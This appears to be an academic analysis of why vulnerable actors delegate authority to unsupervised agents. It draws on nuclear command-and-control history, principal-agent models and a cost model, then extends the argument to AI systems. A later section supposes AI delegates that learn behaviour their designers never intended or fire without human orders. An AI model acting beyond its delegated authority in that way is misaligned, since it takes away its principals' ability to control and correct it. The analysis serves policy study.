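# Vulnerability and the delegation of authority to autonomous agents

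## The always/never dilemma and the three ways of controlling nuclear weapons

One hypothesis is that actors who fear being disarmed, cut off, overrun or overtaken regularly give more authority to agents they cannot supervise, and so will give more of it to AI systems. A government that expects to lose its capital in the first minutes of a war can arrange for officers elsewhere to retaliate without its orders. A company that expects hackers to move faster than its staff can let software shut down parts of its network without asking anyone. Both give up a decision because they fear they won't be able to make it in time. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from nuclear policy.

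The *principal*, such as a president or a company's board, holds authority. The *agent* acts on the principal's behalf and may be an officer, a fixed program or an AI system. *Delegation* means giving the agent the ability to act without a further order. *Pre-delegation* is delegation arranged in advance to take effect under stated conditions, such as loss of contact with the leadership. *Unwanted use* is anything the agent does that the principal would not have ordered, whether by accident, error or disobedience.

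Delegation here concerns the ability to act, and the people who have that ability are often not the ones with the formal right to act. In *The Finger on the Button*, a survey of all nine nuclear-armed states, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) stress that "authority is not the same thing as ability". In most of these states, the legal right to order a launch belongs to someone far above the people who could carry it out. They cite the analyst Bruce Blair on the late Soviet Union, where the president and the defence minister had the right to use nuclear weapons, while the chief of the General Staff and the senior commanders together had the ability. Ability matters more for the hypothesis, because a legal prohibition does not physically stop an officer who has lost contact with the capital and believes that war has begun.

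### A submarine with or without a code

The designers of a submarine that patrols with nuclear missiles can require the crew to enter a code sent from shore before launching, or they can put everything the crew needs on board. The first design lets an enemy disarm the submarine without finding it, by destroying the headquarters that sends the code. Under the second, only procedure, training and loyalty prevent the crew from launching a nuclear strike that no leader ordered.

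Britain and the United States both arm submarines with the Trident missile, but they control it differently. British boats have no coded locks. In *United Kingdom*, Gower (2019), a rear admiral who helped manage the British system until 2014, attributes this to the policy of "last resort", under which a submarine might have to act after a strike had destroyed both the government and its communications. Gower writes that one can deduce from this policy that each boat sails with all the information it needs for a launch. The launch key is on board too. The Japan Times (2025) described a visit to HMS Vanguard during which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, saw where the crew keeps it. Yet only the prime minister, or a deputy named in case the prime minister dies, has the right to order a strike. To guard against an unauthorised launch, the British rely on procedure, which requires two officers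 other than the captain to authenticate any firing message.

American submarine crews could once fire without outside help as well. In 1992 a committee chaired by the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on US nuclear weapons, including whether to put coded devices on those at sea. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994) announced a recommendation to equip every US nuclear system with such devices by 1997. The navy finished the work on its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Lewis and Tertrais note that submarines were the last US force to start needing a coded order from outside.

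The timing fits the hypothesis. The 1992 committee judged that the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and soon afterwards the United States added coded locks, which took away its crews' ability to launch without codes. Britain, which Gower calls relatively small and vulnerable to an overwhelming strike, left its crews with that ability. But the committee also worried about proliferation and a less predictable world, and its remit included accidents and terrorism. A growing fear of unwanted use would therefore also explain the American locks. The British defence ministry has given a reason unrelated to vulnerability. Space Daily's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* recounts that in 2007 the ministry called coded locks "not relevant" because launching a Trident takes so many people. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an American launch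 also takes several people and the United States still added the codes.

### What the dilemma demands

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise, but measures that serve one goal tend to weaken the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the *always/never dilemma*. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, likewise says that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. The 1992 committee called these demands "assure/assure-against".

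Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on the newer nuclear powers, breaks the dilemma into three requirements, each with its own threat:

- The arsenal must be reliable. The threat here is *decapitation*, an attack that kills or isolates the leadership before it can give orders, or that leaves the forces unable to respond.
- It must be safe from accidents. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52 bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana, and about ten hours passed on the runway there before anyone noticed what the aircraft was carrying.
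- It must be secure against unauthorised use. An officer might go rogue. Or a field commander on the point of being overrun might fire rather than lose the weapons to the enemy.

That field commander's case complicates the hypothesis because it is the agent who is afraid, and the fear changes how the agent uses authority it already has. A principal may delegate because it feels vulnerable, then find that its agents feel even more vulnerable.

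Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add civilian control as a further demand, which turns the dilemma into a "trilemma". Officers may want to fire to protect their forces or territory, while civilians might prefer to accept the loss and keep the war from growing. Both would be acting in good faith, but the commander could still do something the president would not have ordered.

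The best-known device on the "never" side is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock inside the weapon that interrupts the firing sequence until someone enters the right code. Some versions destroy critical parts of the weapon if anyone tampers with the lock or keeps entering wrong codes. A related device blocks the missile's launch rather than the warhead's detonation. Even modern locks only delay unauthorized use, because bypassing one is difficult but possible, according to Narang (2019) in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). Codes that unlock a weapon also differ from codes that authenticate an order. An authenticating code proves that the order came from someone entitled to give it. A crew that has only this kind of code can check an order but does not physically need one to fire.

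Coded locks and pre-delegation work against each other. Leaders pre-delegate so that a commander can launch after all contact is lost, which means the commander must already hold everything a launch requires, including the codes. A president who signs a pre-delegation order but keeps the only codes in the capital has given the commander the authority to launch but not the ability. Feaver and Geers conclude that a commander who does have that ability must also be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain.

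### From two types of control to three

A *nuclear command system* is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. Feaver sorted these systems into two types. Under *assertive control*, political leaders keep tight control of the weapons themselves, while under *delegative control*, commanders hold usable weapons and have wide freedom to decide. The two types differ most clearly when communications break. A force under assertive control then tends not to fire. Arceneaux says it "fails safe" if its designers intended this, and "fails impotent" if the leaders wanted it to fire and it could not. A force under delegative control tends to "fail deadly", because crews who are cut off can still fire.

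This older theory already included vulnerability. Lewis and Tertrais quote writers who built on Feaver's work and argued that states move between the two types depending on how urgently their weapons must be used and how much civilians and soldiers trust one another. But reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so Feaver's *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, published in the winter of 1992–93, offered a deductive framework.

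Narang and Arceneaux object that the two-way division leaves out timing. A president cannot personally fire a missile, so someone in the field must eventually hold a working weapon. Narang therefore argues that every nuclear state delegates at some point, and that the useful question is when. One state might store its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime but assemble them and hand them to field units as soon as an enemy army mobilised. Another might intend to keep control until after it had absorbed a nuclear attack. The older scheme would class both as assertive control, although they would behave very differently in a crisis.

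Arceneaux therefore adds a middle type, *conditional control*, and restates the other two in terms of timing. The table combines material from his dissertation and from Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*.

| | Assertive control | Conditional control | Delegative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| When commanders gain the ability to fire | Late in a crisis | Early in a crisis | In peacetime |
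| Administrative controls | Ability held centrally | Central in peacetime, with commanders in a crisis | With commanders at all times |
| Physical controls | Warheads apart from missiles, at scattered sites | Components close together | Weapons assembled and ready |
| Technical controls | Extensive coded locks | Locks, if any, that users can bypass | Few or none |
| Main danger | Decapitation | Unintended escalation | Accidental or unauthorised use |

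The danger in the middle column comes from the handover. Mating warheads to missiles may be a precaution, but it looks like preparation for an attack to an enemy. Officers also gain influence over nuclear decisions just as political oversight weakens and everyone is most likely to misread what they see. Arceneaux considers assertive control the least dangerous for the world at large, but the state that adopts it may be unable to answer a first strike.

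These are ideal types, and real forces combine features from different rows. An American missile submarine carries assembled weapons, as under delegative control, but its crew needs a code from outside to launch them, as under assertive control.

A state may also delegate early for opposite reasons. Narang describes two kinds of state that delegate in peacetime. One has procedures and personnel so good that it can leave usable weapons with its crews with little worry, and he places the Cold War United States and the British submarine force in this group. The other has such fragile communications that it is afraid to wait. He thinks that probably no state today delegates in peacetime for the second reason, which is a problem for any version of the hypothesis in which fear alone leads states to delegate. In his account, the United States faced a Soviet threat severe enough to make delegation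 seem necessary and had enough confidence in its crews to make it seem bearable.

Specialists use "positive control" in two senses. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a commentary on a US military instruction, uses it to mean assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers in the Cold War, used it for a system in which bombers turned back unless their crews received a "go" message, so that no attack went ahead without a human order (Burr 2010, National Security Archive). Calling the first sense *reliability* and the second *human order* avoids the confusion. A system can require a human order without enforcing it. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot who wrote that no electronic lock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs, and who was amazed, looking back, at how completely the system relied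 on the crews' integrity.

### Kinds of vulnerability, and what would count as evidence

*Vulnerability* here means a principal's belief, possibly mistaken, that it may lose the ability to act or respond. There are several kinds of vulnerability, and delegation addresses each differently.

- **Loss of leaders.** The people entitled to give the order may be dead or missing. A state can have missiles that survive an attack and still lack a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, if nobody is left to order their use.
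- **Loss of communications.** The leaders are alive but cannot reach their forces, because an enemy has jammed, cut or hacked the links.
- **Loss of time.** Leaders and links both survive, but the attack will be over before a decision can travel up the chain and back down.
- **Loss of a war.** A stronger enemy may overrun the principal's forces or territory unless weapons are ready for use at the front.
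- **Loss of a competitive position.** A rival may pull ahead for good while the principal's own people are still checking each step. Nobody need attack anyone for this fear to arise.

A frightened government's decision to delegate is weak evidence that vulnerability was the cause, since the government may also have trusted its officers, bowed to pressure from them, or found delegation cheaper than communications that could survive a war. The hypothesis gains support if the principal cites vulnerability in its own papers and delegates only the authority that the danger calls for, such as power to retaliate if the leaders die, rather than a general licence to fire. It gains more if the more exposed of two otherwise similar actors delegates earlier or more widely. The principal's later behaviour is especially informative, because a principal that delegated out of fear should want its authority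 back once the danger has passed, as the United States perhaps did with its submarines.

Exposed principals that keep tight control count against the hypothesis, as do secure principals that delegate for convenience and arrangements that last for decades after the fear that prompted them has passed. Some principals may fear their own agents more than the enemy. Arceneaux includes domestic threats to the regime among the factors that determine how a state controls its nuclear weapons, along with a stronger foreign adversary and the independence of the military.

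All of this is harder to test because states keep the details of their command systems secret and seldom leave their peacetime routines. As Narang concedes, outsiders therefore often infer how a state controls its weapons from its broader nuclear strategy. Because that strategy is a response to the threats the state faces, a finding that threatened states delegate early is partly a result of the method. The finding is convincing only where the evidence about control comes from another source, such as declassified orders, interviews, hardware design or experiments.

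## Why vulnerability should favour delegation, and when it should not

A government that fears decapitation can gain from delegation even if its delegates never fire, because a rival has less reason to strike first if it thinks killing the leaders won't prevent retaliation. But delegation also raises the risk of unwanted use for as long as the delegates can fire. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expect countries that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier automation than secure countries would. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how the risk of a first strike compares with the risk of unwanted use.

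### A worked illustration

This example is illustrative and does not estimate any real country's risks. Suppose that an attack would cut off the leadership with probability *c*. Assume also that leaders always retaliate if they stay in contact and cannot retaliate if they lose it. A rival facing a state without delegates therefore expects retaliation with probability *r* = 1 − *c*. Now suppose the state adds a delegate who would retaliate with probability *d* if the leaders were cut off. The rival's estimate rises to 1 − *c* + *cd*.

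Let the yearly chance of an attack be *k*(1 − *r*). A rival that is certain of retaliation then never attacks, and one that expects none attacks with probability *k* each year. Putting in the two values of *r* gives a yearly chance of *kc* without delegation and *kc*(1 − *d*) with it, so delegation removes *kcd*. If an attack would cost the state *A*, the expected saving is *kcdA* a year. Against this stands *e*, the yearly chance of unwanted use that the delegate brings, multiplied by *U*, the loss from such use. Delegation pays when

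k·c·d·A > e·U

and the two sides balance at a threshold of

c* = eU/(kdA).

The table uses *k* = 0.02, *d* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.002, and treats an attack and an unwanted use as equally bad (*A* = *U*). It gives savings and costs as fractions of the loss from either one.

| Chance that an attack cuts off the leaders | Yearly chance of attack without a delegate | Yearly chance of attack with a delegate | Saving | Cost |
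|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.002 |
| 0.11 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 | 0.002 |

If a state has an even chance of losing its leaders, delegation prevents more than four times the loss it causes. At a 5 per cent chance, delegation causes the same loss but prevents less than half that amount. Delegation becomes worthwhile when the chance exceeds about 11 per cent. Both states face the same enemy and have equally reliable officers, so the comparison isolates the effect of vulnerability that the hypothesis describes.

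The other terms can easily outweigh vulnerability. If the officers were ten times as reliable, the threshold would fall to about 0.011, and a state that was hardly vulnerable might still delegate. Narang's picture of the Cold War United States, with a severe threat and trusted crews, corresponds to a high *k* and a low *e*. The loss *U* depends on the weapon. Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation is much stronger for nuclear-armed air-defence missiles than for offensive weapons. These missiles are useful only for a very short time, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, so an unwanted launch would put less pressure on anyone to escalate.

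A government can also reduce *c* itself. In the illustration, better communications that brought *c* down from 0.5 to 0.05 would cut the yearly chance of attack from 0.01 to 0.001, the same reduction the delegate achieves, without adding unwanted use. Feaver and Geers object that networks able to survive every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, while pre-delegation is "essentially free". That comparison covers only money and leaves out *eU*, the unwanted use that pre-delegation adds.

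They also compare it with other ways of replacing a dead president. The legal line of succession may move too slowly in a war, and few of the officials in it would be ready to manage a war. Passing command automatically down the military ranks could produce several "presidents" at once if communications failed intermittently. Automation can also help without taking the decision away from anyone. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it can carry launch orders through damaged networks and give leaders more time to decide, and both would lower *c*.

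A government that delegates must also decide how many people to trust. Suppose it adds a second delegate, identical to the first and independent of it. The chance that at least one retaliates rises from 0.9 to 0.99, but the yearly chance of unwanted use doubles to 0.004. At *c* = 0.5, adding the second delegate has a benefit of 0.0009 and a harm of 0.002. The harm would exceed the benefit even if the leaders were certain to be cut off.

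### False alarms, secrecy and the rival's reply

The model so far assumes that the delegate never mistakes a fault for an attack. Let *f* be the yearly chance of a fault so convincing that a delegate with nobody to ask would fire, and let *c* be the probability that the delegate is out of contact at that moment, which is higher when links are fragile. The expected loss from delegation becomes (*e* + *fc*)*U*. With *f* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.5, delegation adds an expected loss of 0.012 and prevents one of 0.009. Greater vulnerability widens the gap, because the added loss rises by 0.02 for each unit of *c* and the prevented loss by only 0.018, so delegation is not worthwhile at any value of *c*. With *f* = 0.01, it is worthwhile only when *c* is above 0.25.

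Convincing false alarms do occur. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov's job was to alert the leadership, but a delegate out of contact would have had to decide whether to fire, given the same odds.

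The principal can require stronger evidence before a delegate acts, such as signs of actual nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly did. A stricter condition lowers *f* but also lowers *d*, since some real attacks will not meet it. If it cut *f* from 0.02 to 0.002 and *d* from 0.9 to 0.7, delegation would be worthwhile above a threshold of about 0.17.

The case for delegation also depends on the kind of vulnerability. If a state might lose its leaders but keep its telephones, a delegate can check with other headquarters, so false alarms add little to the risk of delegating. The delegate may not be able to check if the state expects to lose its communications. Leaders who distrust their own systems also have a reason to hold back, and a wargame with 580 players showed that vulnerability can restrain people.

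Secrecy removes the saving, because the yearly chance of attack depends on what the rival expects, and a rival that has never heard of the delegate still expects retaliation with probability 1 − *c*. A government that keeps its instructions hidden, as Eisenhower did, therefore incurs *eU* without gaining any deterrence. A rumour may be enough to make delegation worthwhile. If the rival thinks there is a probability *s* that a delegate exists, the saving is *s* times as large, and at *c* = 0.5 delegation breaks even when *s* is about 0.22. Feaver and Geers write that some disclosure helps deterrence, but too much helps an enemy work out how to defeat the arrangement.

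A government that delegates in complete secrecy must therefore want something other than deterrence. It may value retaliation for its own sake, or hope to destroy enemy forces before they can do more damage. In the illustration, a state at *c* = 0.5 has a 0.01 chance of being attacked each year. It loses its leaders in half of those attacks, and its delegate acts in nine-tenths of those cases, so the yearly chance that the delegate retaliates is 0.0045. To justify a cost of 0.002, the state would have to value that retaliation at nearly half the loss from the attack.

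A state that bluffs, persuading its rival that it has delegated when it has not, gets the benefit of delegation without its risk of unwanted use. Horowitz and colleagues mention that states may threaten to automate their launch procedures to coerce others. A public announcement is therefore weaker evidence of delegation than it looks, especially from a vulnerable state, which has the most to gain from bluffing.

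The rival may respond by delegating too. Each state then risks unwanted use by the other side's delegates as well as its own, and with identical delegates the expected yearly loss to each rises from 0.002 to 0.004. The value of *c* above which both are better off delegating doubles to about 0.22. At *c* = 0.15, each state gains 0.0027 by delegating and loses 0.002 to the risk from its own delegates, so each does better by delegating whatever the other does. But when both delegate, each also loses 0.002 to the risk from the other's delegates and ends up 0.0013 worse off than if neither had delegated. Models of AI races have a similar structure. In practice the loss may more than double, because each side's officers would be watching forces that could move without orders from the capital.

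### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists and political scientists usually study delegation where there is no enemy to deter. Their principals delegate because the agent knows something they don't, and hesitate because the agent wants something different. In the simplest model, a principal wants her action to match circumstances she cannot see, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two. If she decides herself, she does best to aim at the average, and her expected loss is the variance of the circumstances. The agent sees the circumstances perfectly but prefers an action that is off by a fixed amount, its bias, so her loss from delegating is the bias squared. If the two cannot communicate, she should delegate when the squared bias is smaller than the variance. With a standard deviation of 3 and a bias of 2, her expected loss is 9 if she decides herself and 4 if she delegates.

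The rule supports the hypothesis up to a point. Leaders sealed in a bunker know less than leaders in a working capital, so they face more variance, which favours delegation. But an attack may also deprive the delegate of information. If what the agent cannot see has variance *v*, the principal's expected loss from delegating is the squared bias plus *v*. In the example, delegation becomes a mistake once *v* exceeds 5. Fear may also increase the bias, as with the field commander who would rather fire the weapons than lose them.

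This branch of theory goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1984 work, which assumed a continuous range of possible circumstances. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) assumed a short list instead. They found that greater uncertainty need not lead the principal to give an agent of intermediate bias more discretion. A nuclear delegate arguably faces such a list, since the country is either under attack or not.

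When several agents are equally well informed, the principal should pick the one whose preferences are closest to her own, which political scientists call the ally principle. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports that Bendor, Glazer and Hammond (2001) found the principle to hold for fully informed agents but not for agents who lack information or differ in ability. Jo shows that it can fail even with full information if the agent is an organisation. In Jo's model, a subordinate moves first and a boss can overrule the choice but loses something by doing so, so the subordinate departs from the boss's wishes as far as it can without being overruled. By the same logic, a president who delegates to a loyal general also delegates to the general's staff. The evidence from American legislatures is mixed. One study that Jo reviews found that Congress delegates less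 to a president of the other party, but another found no such pattern in state welfare programmes.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot tell the principal what it sees. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, let the two communicate, though a biased agent has a reason to shade the truth. He showed that the principal does better to delegate the decision than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. The result depends on her knowing the agent's bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that either delegating or asking for advice can be better when the bias depends on something that only the agent knows. An officer whose wish to fire depends on whether enemy tanks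 are about to overrun the position would be such an agent.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also tested the choice between delegating and communicating in a laboratory. A manager had three projects to choose from, but only a worker knew which of four situations had arisen. In three of them both preferred the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then decide, or she could delegate the decision and rule out some projects. In theory, she should give the worker full discretion when the chance of conflict is below 30 per cent and none once it passes about 48 per cent. In the experiment, managers often kept the decision and relied on messages, and a greater chance of conflict had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Those who did delegate ruled out more projects as conflict became more likely.

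The stakes were tiny compared with those in war, but the result suggests that the limits on a delegate's authority may respond to circumstances even when the decision to delegate does not. The managers' favourite alternative to delegation was to keep authority and listen, which a president who has lost communications cannot do.

In companies, too, the right to act can be separate from the ability to act. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. A boss who knows little about a proposal approves it because she might replace it with something worse, so the subordinate has real authority without any formal right. Suppose that the boss learns which project is best with probability *p*, the subordinate learns it with probability *q*, and his favourite project gives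 her a fraction *a* of the value of her own favourite. If delegation changes nobody's effort, keeping formal authority is worth *pq*(1 − *a*) of that value to her. With *q* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.6, this is 0.1 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.01 when *p* is 0.05. A boss who knows almost nothing therefore loses very little by delegating, and she gains something if the subordinate works harder once she can no longer overrule him.

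Urgency has the same effect. Aghion and Tirole treat an urgent decision as a product with a short life, so each day the boss spends checking the proposal is a day of lost sales. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once. A leader who is short of time can thus lose real authority without deciding to delegate. A leader who is dead or out of contact cannot even approve a proposal, which every boss in the model can do.

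A principal can reverse some delegated decisions. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which the agent proceeds without approval and the principal may stop the work later at a cost. An administrator can reconnect a server that software has wrongly shut down, which keeps *U* small, but nobody can undo the effects of a nuclear explosion. The same degree of vulnerability could therefore justify wide delegation in a computer network and none in a missile force.

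A correlation between danger and delegation does not by itself show that principals delegate because they fear losing contact. In *Delegation, Risk, and Project Scope*, Roider derives the same correlation from attitudes to risk. In his model, a risk-neutral principal delegates decisions to a risk-averse agent because an agent that can limit its own exposure is more willing to put effort into the project. Roider says that existing evidence also shows more delegation in riskier settings.

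### When the delegate is a machine

Replacing the officer with a program changes every term in the comparison. A machine's speed raises *d*, which matters most when the principal fears running out of time. If an attack leaves so few minutes that a human delegate would respond only one time in five, the threshold is 0.5, and few states would be vulnerable enough to delegate. A machine that responds nine times in ten brings the threshold back down to 0.11. But speed also raises *f*, because it removes the pause in which someone like Petrov might have doubts. Horowitz and colleagues call this tight coupling, meaning that one event sets off the next with little time for a person to step in. They add that systems built on fixed rules often do badly in situations their designers did not foresee, which also raises *f*.

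Unlike officers, copies of a program all make the same mistake. In 2007 a single software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. If ten officers each have an independent 0.002 chance per year of firing without cause, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.02. For ten copies of a program with the same failure rate, the chance is only 0.002, but all ten fire together. The expected number of unwanted launches is the same in both cases. Shared errors therefore make incidents rarer but raise *U*, because a government might manage to explain one stray missile to the other side, whereas ten at once would look like war. Extra copies also don't give the protection that independent delegates do, because whatever disables one copy is likely to disable the rest.

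A ruler who would never trust a general with nuclear weapons might trust a machine, because a program has no ambition for power or promotion. Dessein and Holden (2021) study organisations whose members enjoy power for its own sake. In their model, subordinates make self-serving decisions, and superiors keep decisions they ought to pass down, above all at the top. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people need control them. If the army is disloyal, that motive would be as strong in a secure state as in an exposed one. Lack of ambition does not guarantee obedience, however, and Horowitz and colleagues warn that AI systems can learn behaviour their designers never intended.

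That makes *e* hard to estimate, and experience is little help. If the true yearly chance of unwanted use were 0.002, eighty years would pass without an incident about 85 per cent of the time. If it were 0.02, that would still happen about 20 per cent of the time, yet delegation in the illustration would not be worthwhile for even the most vulnerable state. An officer corps at least builds up a record over decades, whereas a program may behave differently after each update, and its record then starts again. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can learn whether to delegate by trial and error when stakes are low, but that this works less well as the stakes rise.

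Herrmann and colleagues object that the classic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and if she always opens it she averages 2. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but he values every outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and she cannot tell which. If Bob decides, Alice averages about 1.9, because his better information doesn't quite make up for his different preferences.

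*Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers an agent whose bias has a known direction but an unknown size. It shows that a principal who writes the rules for the largest possible bias is also protected against every smaller one. She still needs to know that upper limit, and tests of a complex AI system may not reveal it.

The breadth of the authority also matters. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would let an agent make any decision must share its preferences and trust its beliefs almost completely once she learns how it thinks. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less. It can make sense even when the agent is noticeably misaligned, if the agent is accurate enough or has better options available. It could therefore make sense to let a program disconnect infected computers and do nothing else, but not to put the same program in charge of retaliation.

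Formal limits of this kind do not settle who has real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to systems that select the options a manager sees and describe the trade-offs between them. Such a system can acquire real authority even though the manager signs every decision. Horowitz and colleagues cite flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems it had not flagged and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training. People can also trust algorithms too little. In other experiments, participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing it make mistakes, and preferred human forecasters even after seeing the algorithm do better. A frightened government might therefore defer to a machine it never meant to give authority,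 or refuse to use one that would have served it well.

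## United States: nuclear authority given in advance to commanders, 1950 to 1968

Around 1950, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), had the bombers to fight a nuclear war but no nuclear bombs. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned the bombs and kept them locked up. LeMay sent an officer to the commander of Sandia Base in New Mexico, who held the key, and they reached an understanding that LeMay would take the bombs if Washington was destroyed. Decades later, LeMay said that he would have loaded them onto his aircraft and, under some circumstances, used them without orders. He doubted that he would have retaliated if the enemy had hit only Washington, but he wasn't going to wait until half the country was destroyed.

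No president had agreed to this. LeMay obtained the ability to act, but not the right, from another officer because he feared losing the people who could give him orders. The case only partly fits the hypothesis, because it was the agent, LeMay, who feared decapitation, and the principal, the president, delegated no authority. LeMay also argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. Feaver and Geers report that he later believed he had gained this authority in practice.

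President Truman had deliberately kept the bombs in civilian hands. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, defence officials asked him to give the armed forces custody of them. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, writes that Truman refused, telling them the bomb was not a military weapon. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, explains that Truman controlled the bomb's use by not giving it to the military. The Soviet Union would not test its first atomic device for another year, so a Soviet nuclear attack on Washington was not yet possible. The officials wanted the weapons to be ready for war. Wellerstein (2025) quotes a military committee that argued in the same dispute for making the armed forces responsible for the bombs' "readiness in the case of emergency".

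The armed forces then gained custody of the weapons in stages. Truman transferred nine bombs to the air force in April 1951, during the Korean War. After a practice alert in June 1955, the Department of Defense (1956) warned President Eisenhower that handing over the rest could take dangerously long, even if no enemy disrupted the officials in charge. An agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense required civilian custodians to release finished weapons as soon as the air-defence commander declared an alert, without waiting for a further code word. The secretary of defence insisted that custody did not imply any authority to use the weapons. But custody gave commanders much of the ability to use them, and Eisenhower still had to decide how much authority to give them.

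### Eisenhower's instructions

Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from papers that the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, persuaded a government appeals panel to release. Eisenhower first authorised the use of nuclear weapons in April 1956, for air defence over the United States and its coasts. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that also covered responses to attacks from the sea, to attacks on American forces abroad, and to a nuclear attack on the United States. James Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a White House staff analysis of September 1958, explained that the new authorisation would take effect only once the State and Defense departments had agreed on detailed instructions and the president had approved them. This took until 1959. The surviving text is dated from January 1959 to May 1960. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification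 of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, attributes the range of dates to Eisenhower's continuous effort to get the wording right.

The delegates were the heads of the largest military commands, including SAC and the forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower expected only six or seven officers to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The 1957 authorisation allowed authority to pass only as far down as the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower did not want it to go that far without his specific approval.

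The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent each commander separate orders. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required the commander to wait for the president's order before retaliating, unless communication had become impossible. His authority would lapse as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and then try them all. He also had to warn his bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* allowed the commander to defend American forces abroad and retaliate for an attack on the United States, but its legible parts give him no role in defending American territory. The State Department has published all three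 memoranda.

President Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964 that was much the same. McGeorge Bundy summarised it for him that September in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. The table lists Bundy's four emergencies and adds the kind of vulnerability each rule seems to address.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets | Vulnerability |
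|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea | Loss of time |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea | Loss of time |
| Nuclear attack that has struck the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union | Loss of leaders or communications |
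| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Loss of a war, or of time |

### What the planners said they feared

In their orders, the Joint Chiefs told the SAC commander that the president had delegated authority because an attack might disrupt communications. Two State Department officials, Smith and Bowie (1957), had advised their secretary in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* to accept delegation to SAC for a nuclear attack that cut off the president. In January 1961, Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, showed the arrangements to the incoming President Kennedy and explained that they existed so that the country "could not be caught by surprise". All of these people were writing or speaking in secret to colleagues they had little reason to mislead.

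The limits on the authority also fit the stated fear. A commander could fire without calling the White House only when a call might take longer than the attack. If the weapons would hit the Soviet Union, he first had to try to reach the White House, and he lost his authority when contact was restored. A president who only wanted to avoid making the decision himself would have had no reason to add these conditions.

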